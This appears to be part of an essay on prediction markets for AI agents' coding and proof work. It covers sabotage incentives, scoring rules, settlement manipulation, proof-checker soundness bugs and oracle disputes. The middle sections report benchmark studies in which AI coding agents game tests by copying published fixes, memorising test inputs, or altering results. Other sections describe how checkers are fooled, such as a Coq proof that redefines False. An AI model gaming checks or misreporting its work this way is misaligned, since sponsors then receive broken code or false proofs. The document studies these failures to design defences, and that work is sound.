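A worker stops doing the repairs well before its NO claims would pay more than its bonus. Work that costs *c* and raises the chance of a pass from *s*₀ to *s* adds (*s* − *s*₀)(*w* − *M*) to the worker's expected payout, so the worker does it only if that amount is at least *c*. With the earlier figures, $30 of work raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.9, so *w* − *M* must be at least $43. A worker with a $50 bonus can therefore hold 7 NO claims and still do the repairs. With 8 to 49, it would still prefer the patch to pass but won't do the work. With more than 50, it would pay to make the patch fail.

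A worker without a bonus can choose which side to buy. Suppose it can either do the repairs or spend $1 to delete a line that the patch needs, which guarantees failure. The table shows its average profit if it buys 100 claims on one side and then works to bring about that outcome.

| Price of a YES claim | Buys YES and repairs the patch | Buys NO and breaks the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | +$40 | +$19 |
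| 40¢ | +$20 | +$39 |
| 60¢ | $0 | +$59 |
| 80¢ | −$20 | +$79 |

Sabotage becomes the better choice at about 30 cents. The more confident traders are that the worker will succeed, the more it can earn by failing. Traders who recognise the danger will refuse to sell it cheap NO claims, but an automated market maker sells to anyone. If the worker can guarantee either result, the market maker pays it more for failure than for success by

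*b* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

At *b* = $100, this difference is $40.50 when the price is 60 cents and $220 when it is 90 cents. A bonus for success has to exceed the difference plus the extra cost of repairs over sabotage. A larger subsidy attracts more forecasters but also requires a larger bonus.

If agents on both sides can influence the patch, their efforts may cancel out. Suppose it costs $200*e*² to shift the chance of a pass by *e* in either direction. An agent with 100 YES claims then spends $12.50 to raise the chance by 25 percentage points, and one with 100 NO claims spends $12.50 to lower it by the same amount. Together they spend $25 and the chance doesn't change. Every YES claim is matched by a NO claim, so the same happens with any number of agents that face these costs. But the efforts cancel only if repair and sabotage cost the same, and sabotage can be cheaper because deleting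 one line can undo days of work.

Sponsors can also gain from failure. Adam, who bet that his bug would not be fixed, collects $200 if it isn't. If a fix is worth less than $200 to him, he has a reason to withhold information that Beth needs.

### Forecasts that never reward harm

A sponsor can pay a worker for its forecast without making failure profitable. Suppose the worker states a probability *r*. It receives $100(2*r* − *r*²) if the patch passes and pays $100*r*² if it fails. With belief *q*, it expects

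$100(2*qr* − *r*²),

which is largest at *r* = *q*, where it equals $100*q*². The worker therefore does best to be honest, and its expected pay rises with the patch's chances. Raising the chance from 0.2 to 0.9 increases that pay from $4 to $81, more than enough to cover $30 of work. Making failure certain reduces it to nothing.

The rule loses this property if agents share one price. Suppose someone has already forecast 0.6, and the next agent is paid its own score minus the score of that forecast, as in Hanson's market. The agent gains $16 if it can guarantee a pass but $36 if it can guarantee a failure, because it is paid for correcting an optimistic forecast. The sponsor can avoid this by paying every agent its full score, but the cost grows with the number of agents. Shi, Conitzer and Guo proved that with *n* agents, any forecasting scheme that never rewards harm can cost on the order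 of *n* times as much as one that sometimes does.

### When the sponsor acts on the price

A price can also change the outcome because the sponsor acts on it. In the earlier choice between worker X, with a 60% chance of success, and worker Y, with 50%, an agent earned nothing by pricing Y correctly, because the sponsor hired X and refunded the bets on Y. When the agent instead pushed Y's price to 61 cents, the sponsor hired Y, the worse worker, and the agent earned $19.8 on average.

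Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder showed that the random choice described earlier makes honest pricing the most profitable strategy again if the sponsor divides the gains and losses on the chosen option by that option's chance of being chosen. For example, if the sponsor hires the lower-priced worker one time in ten, it multiplies every gain or loss on that worker's contract by ten when it does so. The expected payment then no longer depends on which worker is likely to be hired. Pricing Y honestly now earns $22.3 on average, while pushing the price to 61 cents still earns only $19.8.

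Occasionally choosing the worse worker does little harm here. Hiring Y one time in ten lowers the chance of a working patch by one percentage point. The multiplied payments are a bigger problem. An agent that raises Y's price from 20 to 50 cents normally risks $47, but now it has to lock up $470. If the contract on Y starts at 50 cents, the sponsor's largest loss on it rises from $69 to $693, and to $6,931 if it hires the less favoured worker only one time in a hundred. The sponsor must also follow the random draw even when market prices have just indicated that the draw picked the worse worker. If agents doubt that the sponsor will do this, they have the same reason as before to mislead it.

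### A soldier's bet

Public prediction markets already have traders who know about events in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel to win $400K Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that in April 2026 American prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who had helped plan and carry out the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A regulator's complaint alleges that he staked more than $32,500 between 30 December and 2 January, mostly in the hours before the raid, and made over $404,000 on claims that Maduro would lose power by 31 January. That implies an average price of roughly 7 cents a claim.

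Van Dyke pleaded not guilty (CBS News, *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to charges of gambling on Maduro raid*, 2026). In October, a judge was still considering whether the bet was insider trading (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026). Polymarket says it noticed the trades and reported them.

If the allegations are true, the bets made the price more accurate, but people who sold claims for a few cents without knowing about the raid lost money. The bets could also have warned the raid's target. A patch market can't ban all trading on private knowledge, because the sponsor is paying agents to find things out. It can ban trading on knowledge that an agent obtained by breaking a duty, such as by looking at confidential tests. Without such a ban, other agents would protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling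 prices.

### Moving the price that settles the bet

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compares trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was almost four times as large in windows where the result was still close. Part of the price movement disappeared within ten seconds, whereas traders reacting to real news would have moved the price for longer.

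Dai and colleagues then looked at the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it. They identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in these windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. They chose these accounts by their profits, so some may just have been lucky. The 34% loss rate is better evidence, because a trader's luck in choosing a side can't make near-certain results fail so often.

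In August, Polymarket began to settle the contract on the average price over a period, soon set at 60 seconds, instead of on the price at one instant. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. By the same method, Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and made only $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts that had merely been lucky would also have made less afterwards, but late pushes also stopped overturning results. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had shown little sign of manipulation even before the change.

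Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that manipulation can be a rational response to badly designed rules, so designers should examine the rules as well as the agents. The Bitcoin contract supports this view, since one change to the settlement rule achieved what policing hundreds of accounts might not have. A patch market faces a similar risk if it requires the code to finish within two seconds in a single run at noon on Friday, because an agent holding NO claims could overload the computer at that time. Using the median of a hundred runs at random times would make this much harder.

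### Restrictions on who may trade

The sponsor could limit each agent to 50 claims, which would cap what a saboteur can collect. A worker needs only 43 YES claims to make $30 of repairs worthwhile, so the limit would still allow honest work. The sponsor would need to offer a $93 bonus to keep a worker making repairs even if it held 50 NO claims.

But the limit also restrains agents that want to correct a false price. At *b* = $100, buying 50 NO claims lowers a price of 95 cents only to 92 cents. An operator can evade the limit by using ten accounts to hold 500 claims, which honest operators are the least likely to do. The limit therefore works only if the exchange knows who controls each account.

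Barring workers from holding NO claims deals with sabotage more directly. The rule has to cover every equivalent trade, because a worker could otherwise split $1 into a YES and a NO claim and sell the YES claim, or build the same position from linked contracts. It may also need to stop workers from selling YES claims they bought earlier, since a worker that has sold all its claims no longer gains from finishing the job. However, the worker is often the first to know that the patch is likely to fail, and these rules prevent it from lowering the price by trading on that knowledge. The sponsor can ask the worker for a forecast separately and pay for it under a rule that never rewards failure.

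A stricter arrangement lets forecasters read the code and trade but not change the code, while workers can change it but not trade. This stops a forecaster from breaking the patch itself, but not from paying a worker to do so. Suppose a worker is due a $50 bonus and a forecaster holds 200 NO claims. If the forecaster pays the worker $100 to let the patch fail, the worker is $50 better off, before counting the work it saves, and the forecaster keeps $100 that it would otherwise have lost. The sponsor has to compare the bonus with all the NO claims that a group of cooperating agents might hold. If the same operator runs both the worker and the forecaster, it can have the worker let the patch fail without a bribe.

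## Can the automatic checker be fooled?

An agent that holds YES claims can get paid without a working patch or an accomplice if it can make the checker report a pass. The table lists three faults that would let it do this.

| Fault | In a patch market | In a market for proofs |
|---|---|---|
| The written condition differs from what the sponsor wanted | No test uses a date in a leap year, and the patch fails on those dates | The formal statement leaves out an assumption, as in Bailey's bounty on π |
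| The checker accepts something false | The testing program counts a crashed test as a pass | The proof checker accepts an invalid step |
| Someone tampers with the software around the checker | The patch alters the program that reports the results | The submission changes what a word in the statement means |

If the condition is wrong, the contract still settles correctly, because the patch did pass the tests and traders could have foreseen that by reading them. Only the sponsor fails to get what they wanted. If the checker is faulty or someone has tampered with it, the contract pays the wrong side, and holders of NO claims lose money on a patch that never met the condition. Tampering is a realistic danger. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, relied on test results that the submitted patch itself could alter.

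### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

Patches that pass every test are often not good enough to use. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens on real bug reports from SWE-bench. Four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who had written each one. They also reviewed a sample of human patches that their projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

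At that rate, a sponsor that pays a $40 bounty for each passing patch spends about $80 for each usable patch. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their patches after feedback, so newer agents that can revise theirs may well do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some tests demand details that the task description never mentions, so correct patches fail. Others check too little, which was the problem human reviewers named most often in 9.4% of the tasks. In a patch market, a worker who has fixed the bug but fails an overly strict test loses money to the holders of NO claims, who often include the sponsor who chose the tests.

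The gap between passing the tests and doing the job can be wider for large programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that each covered a single feature. Hidden tests then combined those features, for instance with a database query that joins two tables and groups the results. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Their pass rate on the hidden tests was up to 21 percentage points lower on tasks of under 10,000 lines, and up to 100 points lower on tasks of over 25,000 lines.

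One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing what the reward is for. But an agent that builds each feature honestly and fails to make them work together also produces a gap. In either case, the sponsor gets a program that doesn't work.

### How often agents cheat

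Distinguishing cheating from poor work requires examining how the agent got its result. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had language models review 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They counted a run as a violation only if its record showed a concrete shortcut, evidence that the agent took it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. To check the automatic review, two of the researchers classified 39 runs by hand. The two agreed on 31, and the automatic review matched them on all 31.

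The table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro. A task counts as a violation if any passing run on it was one.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

The latest models passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the drop, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. A change in the test environment might explain more. In many violations, the model copied the published fix from the project's stored history, and Luo and colleagues did not make sure that every model had the same access to that history or to the internet. Rates also differed greatly between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out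 by typing commands, the rate was 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1–5% for the Claude models.

The SWE-Bench Pro rates probably exaggerate the danger to a sponsor. Copying a fix defeats a benchmark's purpose of measuring skill, but a sponsor who wants a working patch has little reason to object if the agent finds an existing one. A new bug has no published fix to copy. The rates are better evidence of how readily some models take a shortcut when they find one.

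*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this directly with tasks whose tests can't be passed honestly, so any agent that passes must have cheated. Leading models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more. But in SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible because a stronger model is better both at writing the program and at finding ways to cheat instead.

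Agents may also cheat more when they can see how the checker works. Luo and colleagues cite an audit that METR published in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the scoring program was visible in the first set. This is a problem for a market because traders need to know the tests to price a claim, but a worker who knows the tests can also see which kinds of cheating they would miss.

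The sponsor could keep some tests hidden and publish their digital fingerprint on Monday so it couldn't change them later. But a sponsor could profit from its NO claims by writing hidden tests that no patch can pass. Zhao and colleagues ruled this out by checking that a finished reference program passed every test, but a sponsor with a finished program wouldn't need the market. Someone who holds neither YES nor NO claims on the patch could write the hidden tests instead.

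Hidden tests are also better at finding broken programs than at finding cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little to detecting cheating on short programming problems. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at detecting it in clear cases.

### The bitcoin market for Coq proofs

A proof checker has a narrower job than a test suite, but a single mistake can do far more damage. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Proof systems have a statement, usually called False, that nobody should be able to prove, because anyone who did could prove everything else.

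This problem helped to end an early market for proofs. Yoichi Hirai ran a website where people offered bitcoin for proofs in Coq, a proof system now called Rocq. Slides from a talk he gave, Hirai (2017), in *Blockchains*, show the site as it looked in January 2014. To test the site, he had offered 0.999 bitcoin for a proof of False. On 3 January, someone collected the money by submitting a file that first redefined "False" as something easy to prove. Coq checked the file correctly, but the website didn't make sure that "False" still had its original meaning.

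The site's news page called the reward "well deserved" and announced a new bounty on False. But Hirai then writes that "anything was provable in Coq" and that he closed the site. *Mathematics as a service* (2020) also attributes the closure to consistency bugs in the verifier.

In the discussion that Khoriaty started among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled that whenever someone found a proof of False, all the bounties were gone immediately. His impression was that the organisers eventually gave up for this reason. Copies of the site from 2014 show a payment only for False itself, so they don't confirm that all the bounties went at once. The sums were small, and another user in the discussion remembered earning about 5 euros' worth of bitcoin.

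### One flaw pays on every contract

The same danger came up when Fomin presented his bounty system for Lean. One user suggested that he post a bounty for False, so that people could start pointing out weaknesses. Another, Geoffrey Irving, asked whether every bounty was already a bounty for False, since anyone who proves False can collect them all.

Suppose a sponsor opens 1,000 markets like the earlier one on "someone will prove A by 31 December", each with a different statement and up to $30 for a prover. An agent that proves one statement honestly earns at most $30. An agent with a proof of False can "prove" all of them and earn up to $30,000. If a search for a flaw costs *F* and succeeds with probability *a*, it pays when

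*aV* > *F*,

where *V* is the profit available on all open contracts together. With a cost of $10,000 and an even chance of success, the search pays once *V* exceeds $20,000, which takes 667 of these markets. Each new contract makes an attack on all the others more attractive, although the checker is no weaker than before. Better AI models have the same effect if they make the search cheaper.

A market with logical share splitting would be even more vulnerable, because it gives away claims on a contradiction. An agent with a proof of False could redeem these claims for $1 each until it had emptied the market. Full collateral guarantees payment only if the checker never accepts both a statement and its opposite.

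In the same discussion, Mario Carneiro, who develops proof checkers, warned that on a blockchain "every piece of code is its own bug bounty". He advised against putting much money into such a market because people would empty it several times. He also recommended simpler systems, such as Metamath and HOL Light, over Lean, which wasn't designed to withstand attack. A simpler checker has fewer places for mistakes, but Fomin wanted to use Lean because many people already write proofs in it.

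### Lean's record in 2026

A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a false statement. In Lean, a program called the kernel makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof, and AI models helped people find several soundness bugs in it in the summer of 2026. The first fix came on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits the discovery of that bug to Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

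On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

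skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length from the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the corrected release the same day.

According to de Moura, the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's checker and one in Nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. De Moura concluded that independent checkers still help, but only if people keep all of them up to date. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its developers had modelled the relevant part on Lean's code.

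De Moura commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI models are very good at exploiting such bugs (Openwall, 2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists further soundness fixes from August, several for problems that OpenAI found with its internal models. Nanoda caught two of the resulting false proofs but accepted another.

A later flaw lay outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes using the flaw to make Lean accept a few lines of code as a proof of the theorem. Anyone who listed the proof's assumptions would have seen one that didn't belong. The developers fixed part of the problem within about three hours and the rest within five days.

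These bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary mathematics in Lean, because an honest mathematician is very unlikely to run into one. But in a market, agents have a financial reason to look for them.

Two researchers in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to check software, have bet $256 on whether such a trick will also get past people. One wins if, within a year, somebody posts an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator, and experienced Lean users take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

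The researcher who expects this argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on proofs, using Lean's verdict as the reward, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Code can also be very hard for people to read, and nobody can guarantee that a system is secure.

The other researcher also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will see through it. Lean lets them examine a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to look wrong in at least one of them. The commands needed to subvert Lean are also distinctive and easy to search for. The researcher worries more about a small trick inside an enormous proof. Enormous proofs already exist. Trail of Bits puts Anthropic's genuine formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million lines.

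### Fixed statements and several checkers

The simplest defence is to fix the exact statement, and the definition of every term in it, before trading starts. Fomin soon switched to SafeVerify, a program that checks that a submission proves the statement in the bounty and relies only on Lean's three standard assumptions. These checks should stop both the trick with "False" and the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They can't help if the sponsor wrote the wrong statement.

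A sponsor can also require several checkers to agree. If each of two checkers accepts a given false proof one time in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept it one time in ten thousand. But the second adds no protection if they share the same mistake, as happened with the August proof that fooled both Lean and nanoda, and with the bug that lean4lean had copied. Adding checkers makes it harder to find a false proof that they all accept, but an attacker can test proofs on every checker in private and submit only one that passes.

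Requiring checkers to agree can also exclude valid proofs. In the Lean Kernel Arena's tests, the experimental checker *sonanoda* rejected all 49 invalid proofs but accepted only 100 of the 102 valid ones. A worker with one of the other two proofs would lose its money if the contract required *sonanoda* to agree.

### Delays, caps and a reward for False

In the discussion of Fomin's bounty system, Bolton Bailey suggested delaying every payment by about a week. If somebody found a proof of False in that time, a group of trusted people would take control of the money. The delay costs almost no interest, and it would have been long enough to stop a payment for the Collatz disproof, which was public for three days before Gopinathan reported the bug.

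The delay only helps if people can read the proofs while they wait. A market that keeps proofs confidential for years, as some provers would like, gives up most of this protection. The contract should also say that the newest version of the checker decides at the end of the week. A valid proof can be run again after a fix, but a contract tied to an old version would have to pay for a proof known to be false.

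Traders may still lose money during the delay. Once the checker has accepted a false proof, an attacker can sell YES claims for perhaps 98 cents each to people who trust the result. If someone then shows that the proof is false, the sponsor keeps its money and the buyers lose theirs. The market could suspend trading until the week is over, or buyers could insist on a larger discount.

If someone catches the false proofs before payment with probability *d*, and the attacker can't sell its claims early, the search for a flaw pays only when

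*a*(1 − *d*)*V* > *F*.

With an 80% chance of detection, the earlier $10,000 search becomes profitable once *V* exceeds $100,000 instead of $20,000. The operator could cap the open claims to keep *V* below that level. But that level depends on the cost of a search, which nobody knows exactly and which probably falls with each new model. An agent can also exploit the same flaw in every market that uses the checker, so an operator that caps only its own market may still be exposed.

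A standing reward for a proof of False gives people who find a flaw a reason to report it. In this example, an agent that has found a flaw can expect to make $6,000 by attacking contracts worth $30,000, so it does better to report the flaw if the reward is above $6,000. The reward has to be larger to get people to start looking, because a search that costs $10,000 and succeeds half the time is worth starting only if the reward is above $20,000. The operator should refuse to pay a finder who has already used the flaw on other contracts, who could otherwise collect both the reward and the profit from the attack.

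The reward could be a binary claim on "this checker will accept a proof of False by 31 December". This contract is unusual because even a fooled checker settles it correctly. Other sponsors could also infer from its price how far traders trust the checker. Hirai, who said after his experience that he trusted bounties more than proof checkers, put 1,000 ether into a wallet program he had proved correct and invited people to take it. A large reward that nobody collects is some evidence that a system is sound, but only if an attacker couldn't earn more by keeping the flaw secret.

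### Attacking the tests first

Test suites have no single statement like False, but a sponsor can offer a reward for a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug. The sponsor has to do this before trading opens, while it can still change the tests. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes an automated version, in which one agent attacks the checker and another repairs it. Luo and colleagues report that attacks succeeded on 16% of 1,968 tasks when the attacker had only the task description. On one benchmark, repairs reduced the attack success rate from 62% to zero.

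A repair may block one route to an answer and leave another open. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a first repair stopped agents from reading a protected file in the project's history, but a second copy remained elsewhere. The repair seemed to work because the original attack now failed, but in seven fresh attempts, one agent found the other copy. A sponsor should therefore let new agents attempt the repaired task, not only repeat the original attack.

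The fresh attempts also show whether an honest agent can still succeed. In another task, three models had downloaded a published description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct themselves. After the researchers blocked internet access, only one of nine attempts passed, and it did so honestly. A YES claim priced on the earlier passes would have been far too expensive.

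## Who decides when a settlement is disputed?

Suppose a contract pays YES claims if "this patch passes the test suite by Friday noon". A worker submits the patch at 11:58, the tests take ten minutes, and every test passes. Holders of YES claims argue that the patch arrived on time, while holders of NO claims argue that it hadn't passed by noon. Both sides accept the checker's report, so it can't settle the dispute, and someone has to decide what the contract meant.

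A sponsor can prevent this dispute by stating in advance that the time of submission counts. Questions about the wider world are harder to define precisely. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a contract that required a "permanent" peace deal. Traders disagreed over the contract when the parties reached an interim agreement instead.

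Sources can also contradict each other. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes a contract on Venezuela's presidential election with more than $6 million in trades. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so official information conflicted with much of the press coverage. Naming a single source avoids such conflicts but exposes traders to that source's mistakes. A contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end relied on a government website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until 13 November, so traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

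Other outcomes need judgement no matter how carefully someone writes the contract. For example, a sponsor who wants a patch that is "easy to maintain" can't freeze a test suite in advance that checks for this.

### Settled unless somebody objects

Kalshi's own staff decide such cases. Polymarket uses an outside service called UMA, which follows a method known as optimistic settlement because it treats a result as correct unless somebody challenges it. Applied to the patch, it works like this:

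1. After the deadline, anyone may propose a result, say YES, by posting a bond. On UMA the bond is typically $750.
2. A window opens, lasting between two hours and two days. If nobody objects, the result stands and the proposer gets the bond back.
3. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can challenge it during the window by posting an equal bond.
4. A judge or a vote then decides. On UMA, holders of the service's digital token vote over two to four days, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.
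5. The losing side forfeits its bond, some or all of which can go to the winner, and the contract pays out.

The method is cheap because the last three steps are rare. According to Kota, people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals on UMA. Most disputes that reach a vote are also fairly dull. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, collected 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in the verdict "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed a result before the rules allowed one. (An oracle, in blockchain jargon, is whatever tells a program what happened outside it.)

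### Why few people check

When results are nearly always right, people have little reason to check them. Suppose a check takes twenty minutes, worth about $4, and a successful challenger collects the $750 bond. Checking then pays only if more than one result in 188 is wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, a checker does $4 of work for an average reward of 75 cents. Worker bonds had the same weakness, because deterring cheats also reduces the income of the people who catch them.

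Traders have a further reason to check, because a false result costs them their winnings. A trader with 5,000 NO claims on a patch that failed would lose $5,000 if the contract were wrongly settled as YES. Even if only one result in a thousand is wrong, a check is worth $5.75 to that trader, but only 85 cents to a trader with 100 claims. Large contracts therefore tend to have someone checking them, while a sponsor with 5,000 small contracts may have nobody checking them.

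A large bond partly makes up for this. A proposer that can gain $100 from a false result but lose $750 if somebody challenges it should stay honest if the chance of a successful challenge is above about 12%. The sponsor can raise that chance by planting false results. If it plants one in every hundred contracts, someone who checks every result earns an average of $7.50 per result for $4 of work. The sponsor could hire someone to do the checks for less, but it wouldn't know whether that person was doing them.

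AI should make checks much cheaper. UMA's own bot costs about half a cent per result, but it makes mistakes, and a mistaken challenge costs $750, so a person would have to review whatever it flags. Kota puts the bot's accuracy at about 90% in one passage and 78% in another. Suppose one result in a thousand is false and the bot is equally accurate on true and false results. At 78%, it flags about 220 results per thousand, and reviewing them costs $882, more than the $585 that the bonds bring in on average. At 90%, it flags about 100, and the checker makes a profit of roughly $270.

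### What it must cost to swing a vote

A challenge helps only if the vote that follows is honest. Suppose the patch has clearly passed and a million NO claims are trading at 1 cent each. An attacker buys them all for $10,000. If it can get the voters to declare NO, it collects $1 million.

Write π for the most that an attacker can gain from a false result, *W* for the value of the tokens that take part in the vote, and α for the share of the vote that decides it. The attacker needs tokens worth α*W*. If it loses them afterwards, the attack doesn't pay as long as

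α*W* ≥ π, or *W* ≥ π/α.

Liu and colleagues use UMA's threshold of 65%. At that threshold, protecting $1 million takes about $1.54 million in voting tokens. If only $1 million in tokens is used to vote, an attacker needs $650,000 of them and makes $340,000 even if it loses them all.

UMA, however, penalizes the minority in a vote and lets the winners keep their tokens. An attacker who wins the vote therefore takes a loss only if the scandal lowers the token's price. If the price halves, the attacker loses $325,000 on its tokens but is still $665,000 ahead. Liu and colleagues point out that this loss is unrelated to the size of the contract under attack, and that none of it goes to the people who were cheated.

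The attacker can also bribe token holders instead of owning tokens itself, and the bribe can be small if the holders expect to be on the winning side.

The penalty for minority votes creates a problem even without an attacker. It is meant to encourage correct answers, but it rewards voters for predicting how the others will vote. A voter who thinks the answer is NO but expects the largest holders to choose YES does better by voting YES.

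### Two disputed contracts

In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trades was to resolve YES if Ukraine agreed to a mineral deal with the United States before April. There was no qualifying agreement, but someone proposed YES, someone else challenged the proposal, and UMA voters upheld it. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, a single actor used 25% of the voting power. That is well short of the 65% needed, so other voters must have sided with that actor, either because they agreed or because they didn't want to end up in the minority.

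In the larger dispute of June 2026, by contrast, everyone agreed on the facts. The contract was on whether the company Strategy, which holds over 800,000 bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Holders of YES claims argued that the sale had happened in time. Polymarket replied in a bulletin that no company statement, blockchain records or credible reporting had confirmed it in time. The price of YES fell below 1 cent. Trading volume exceeded $60 million, but less than that depended on the result, because volume counts every resale. The ruling was NO, and some traders sued. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported in July on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

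Many UMA voters also bet on Polymarket. The Wall Street Journal examined a year of blockchain data and linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, in an investigation Mint republished as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. At least one voter had money on the result in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes.

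These figures don't show that any vote was wrong, and a voter with money on the result may have had too few tokens to affect it. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost. Polymarket said only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. Still, when ten wallets hold half the votes, an attacker has few people to win over. Disputes are also increasing. The first months of 2026 had more than 1,150, already more than all of 2025.

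One voter who routinely bet on the contracts he was helping to judge defended the practice to the Journal, saying that traders have a reason to research a dispute properly, while voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on it. He has a point about effort, since a voter with no bets gains little from careful research. But a bet also gives a voter a reason to look for evidence for one side, and to vote for that side whatever the evidence shows.

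Polymarket's staff used to decide disputes themselves. The company handed the task to UMA in early 2022, when it reached a settlement with an American regulator. The change supported its argument that it was an offshore platform outside US rules, so accuracy was not the only consideration in its choice of judge.

### Making voters liable for a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues propose that voters should be able to lose their stake even after winning the vote. When someone challenges a result, their protocol uses the total value of outstanding claims to estimate the most that an attacker could gain, π. The vote goes ahead only if voters commit at least π/α in stake to the contract. The contract pays out as soon as the vote is decided, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked, for 48 hours in their simulations. Meanwhile, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a second authority. If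 this authority finds the vote wrong, the voters who backed the winning answer lose their stake, which goes to compensate the traders they harmed, but the original payout is not reversed.

The protocol also has to stop voters from using the same stake to attack several contracts at once. A voter with $100,000 at stake has no reason to swing one contract worth $50,000, but could profit by swinging three of them. The protocol therefore assigns part of each voter's stake to every contract it supports and checks that these parts don't add up to more than the voter's total stake. Liu and colleagues prove that manipulation is unprofitable for any group of voters on any set of contracts that passes both tests.

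To get voters to take part, the protocol offers a fixed reward for each contract, which they share in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a contract needs $100,000 of stake, one voter has $80,000 and another has $40,000, and each would spend $4 on checking the evidence. The smallest reward that covers both voters' costs is $12, which gives them $8 and $4. A third voter with $20,000 would get less than $2, so it would not take part.

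Liu and colleagues estimated realistic rewards from 3,029 Polymarket contracts that had gone to a UMA vote and the stakes that UMA voters held at the time. They couldn't observe what a check costs a voter, so they tried three average costs.

| Average cost of a check | What it stands for | Reward sufficient for 99% of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | An AI agent with web search | about $20 |
| $1 | About 5 minutes of a person's time | about $120 |
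| $4 | About 20 minutes of a person's time | about $480 |

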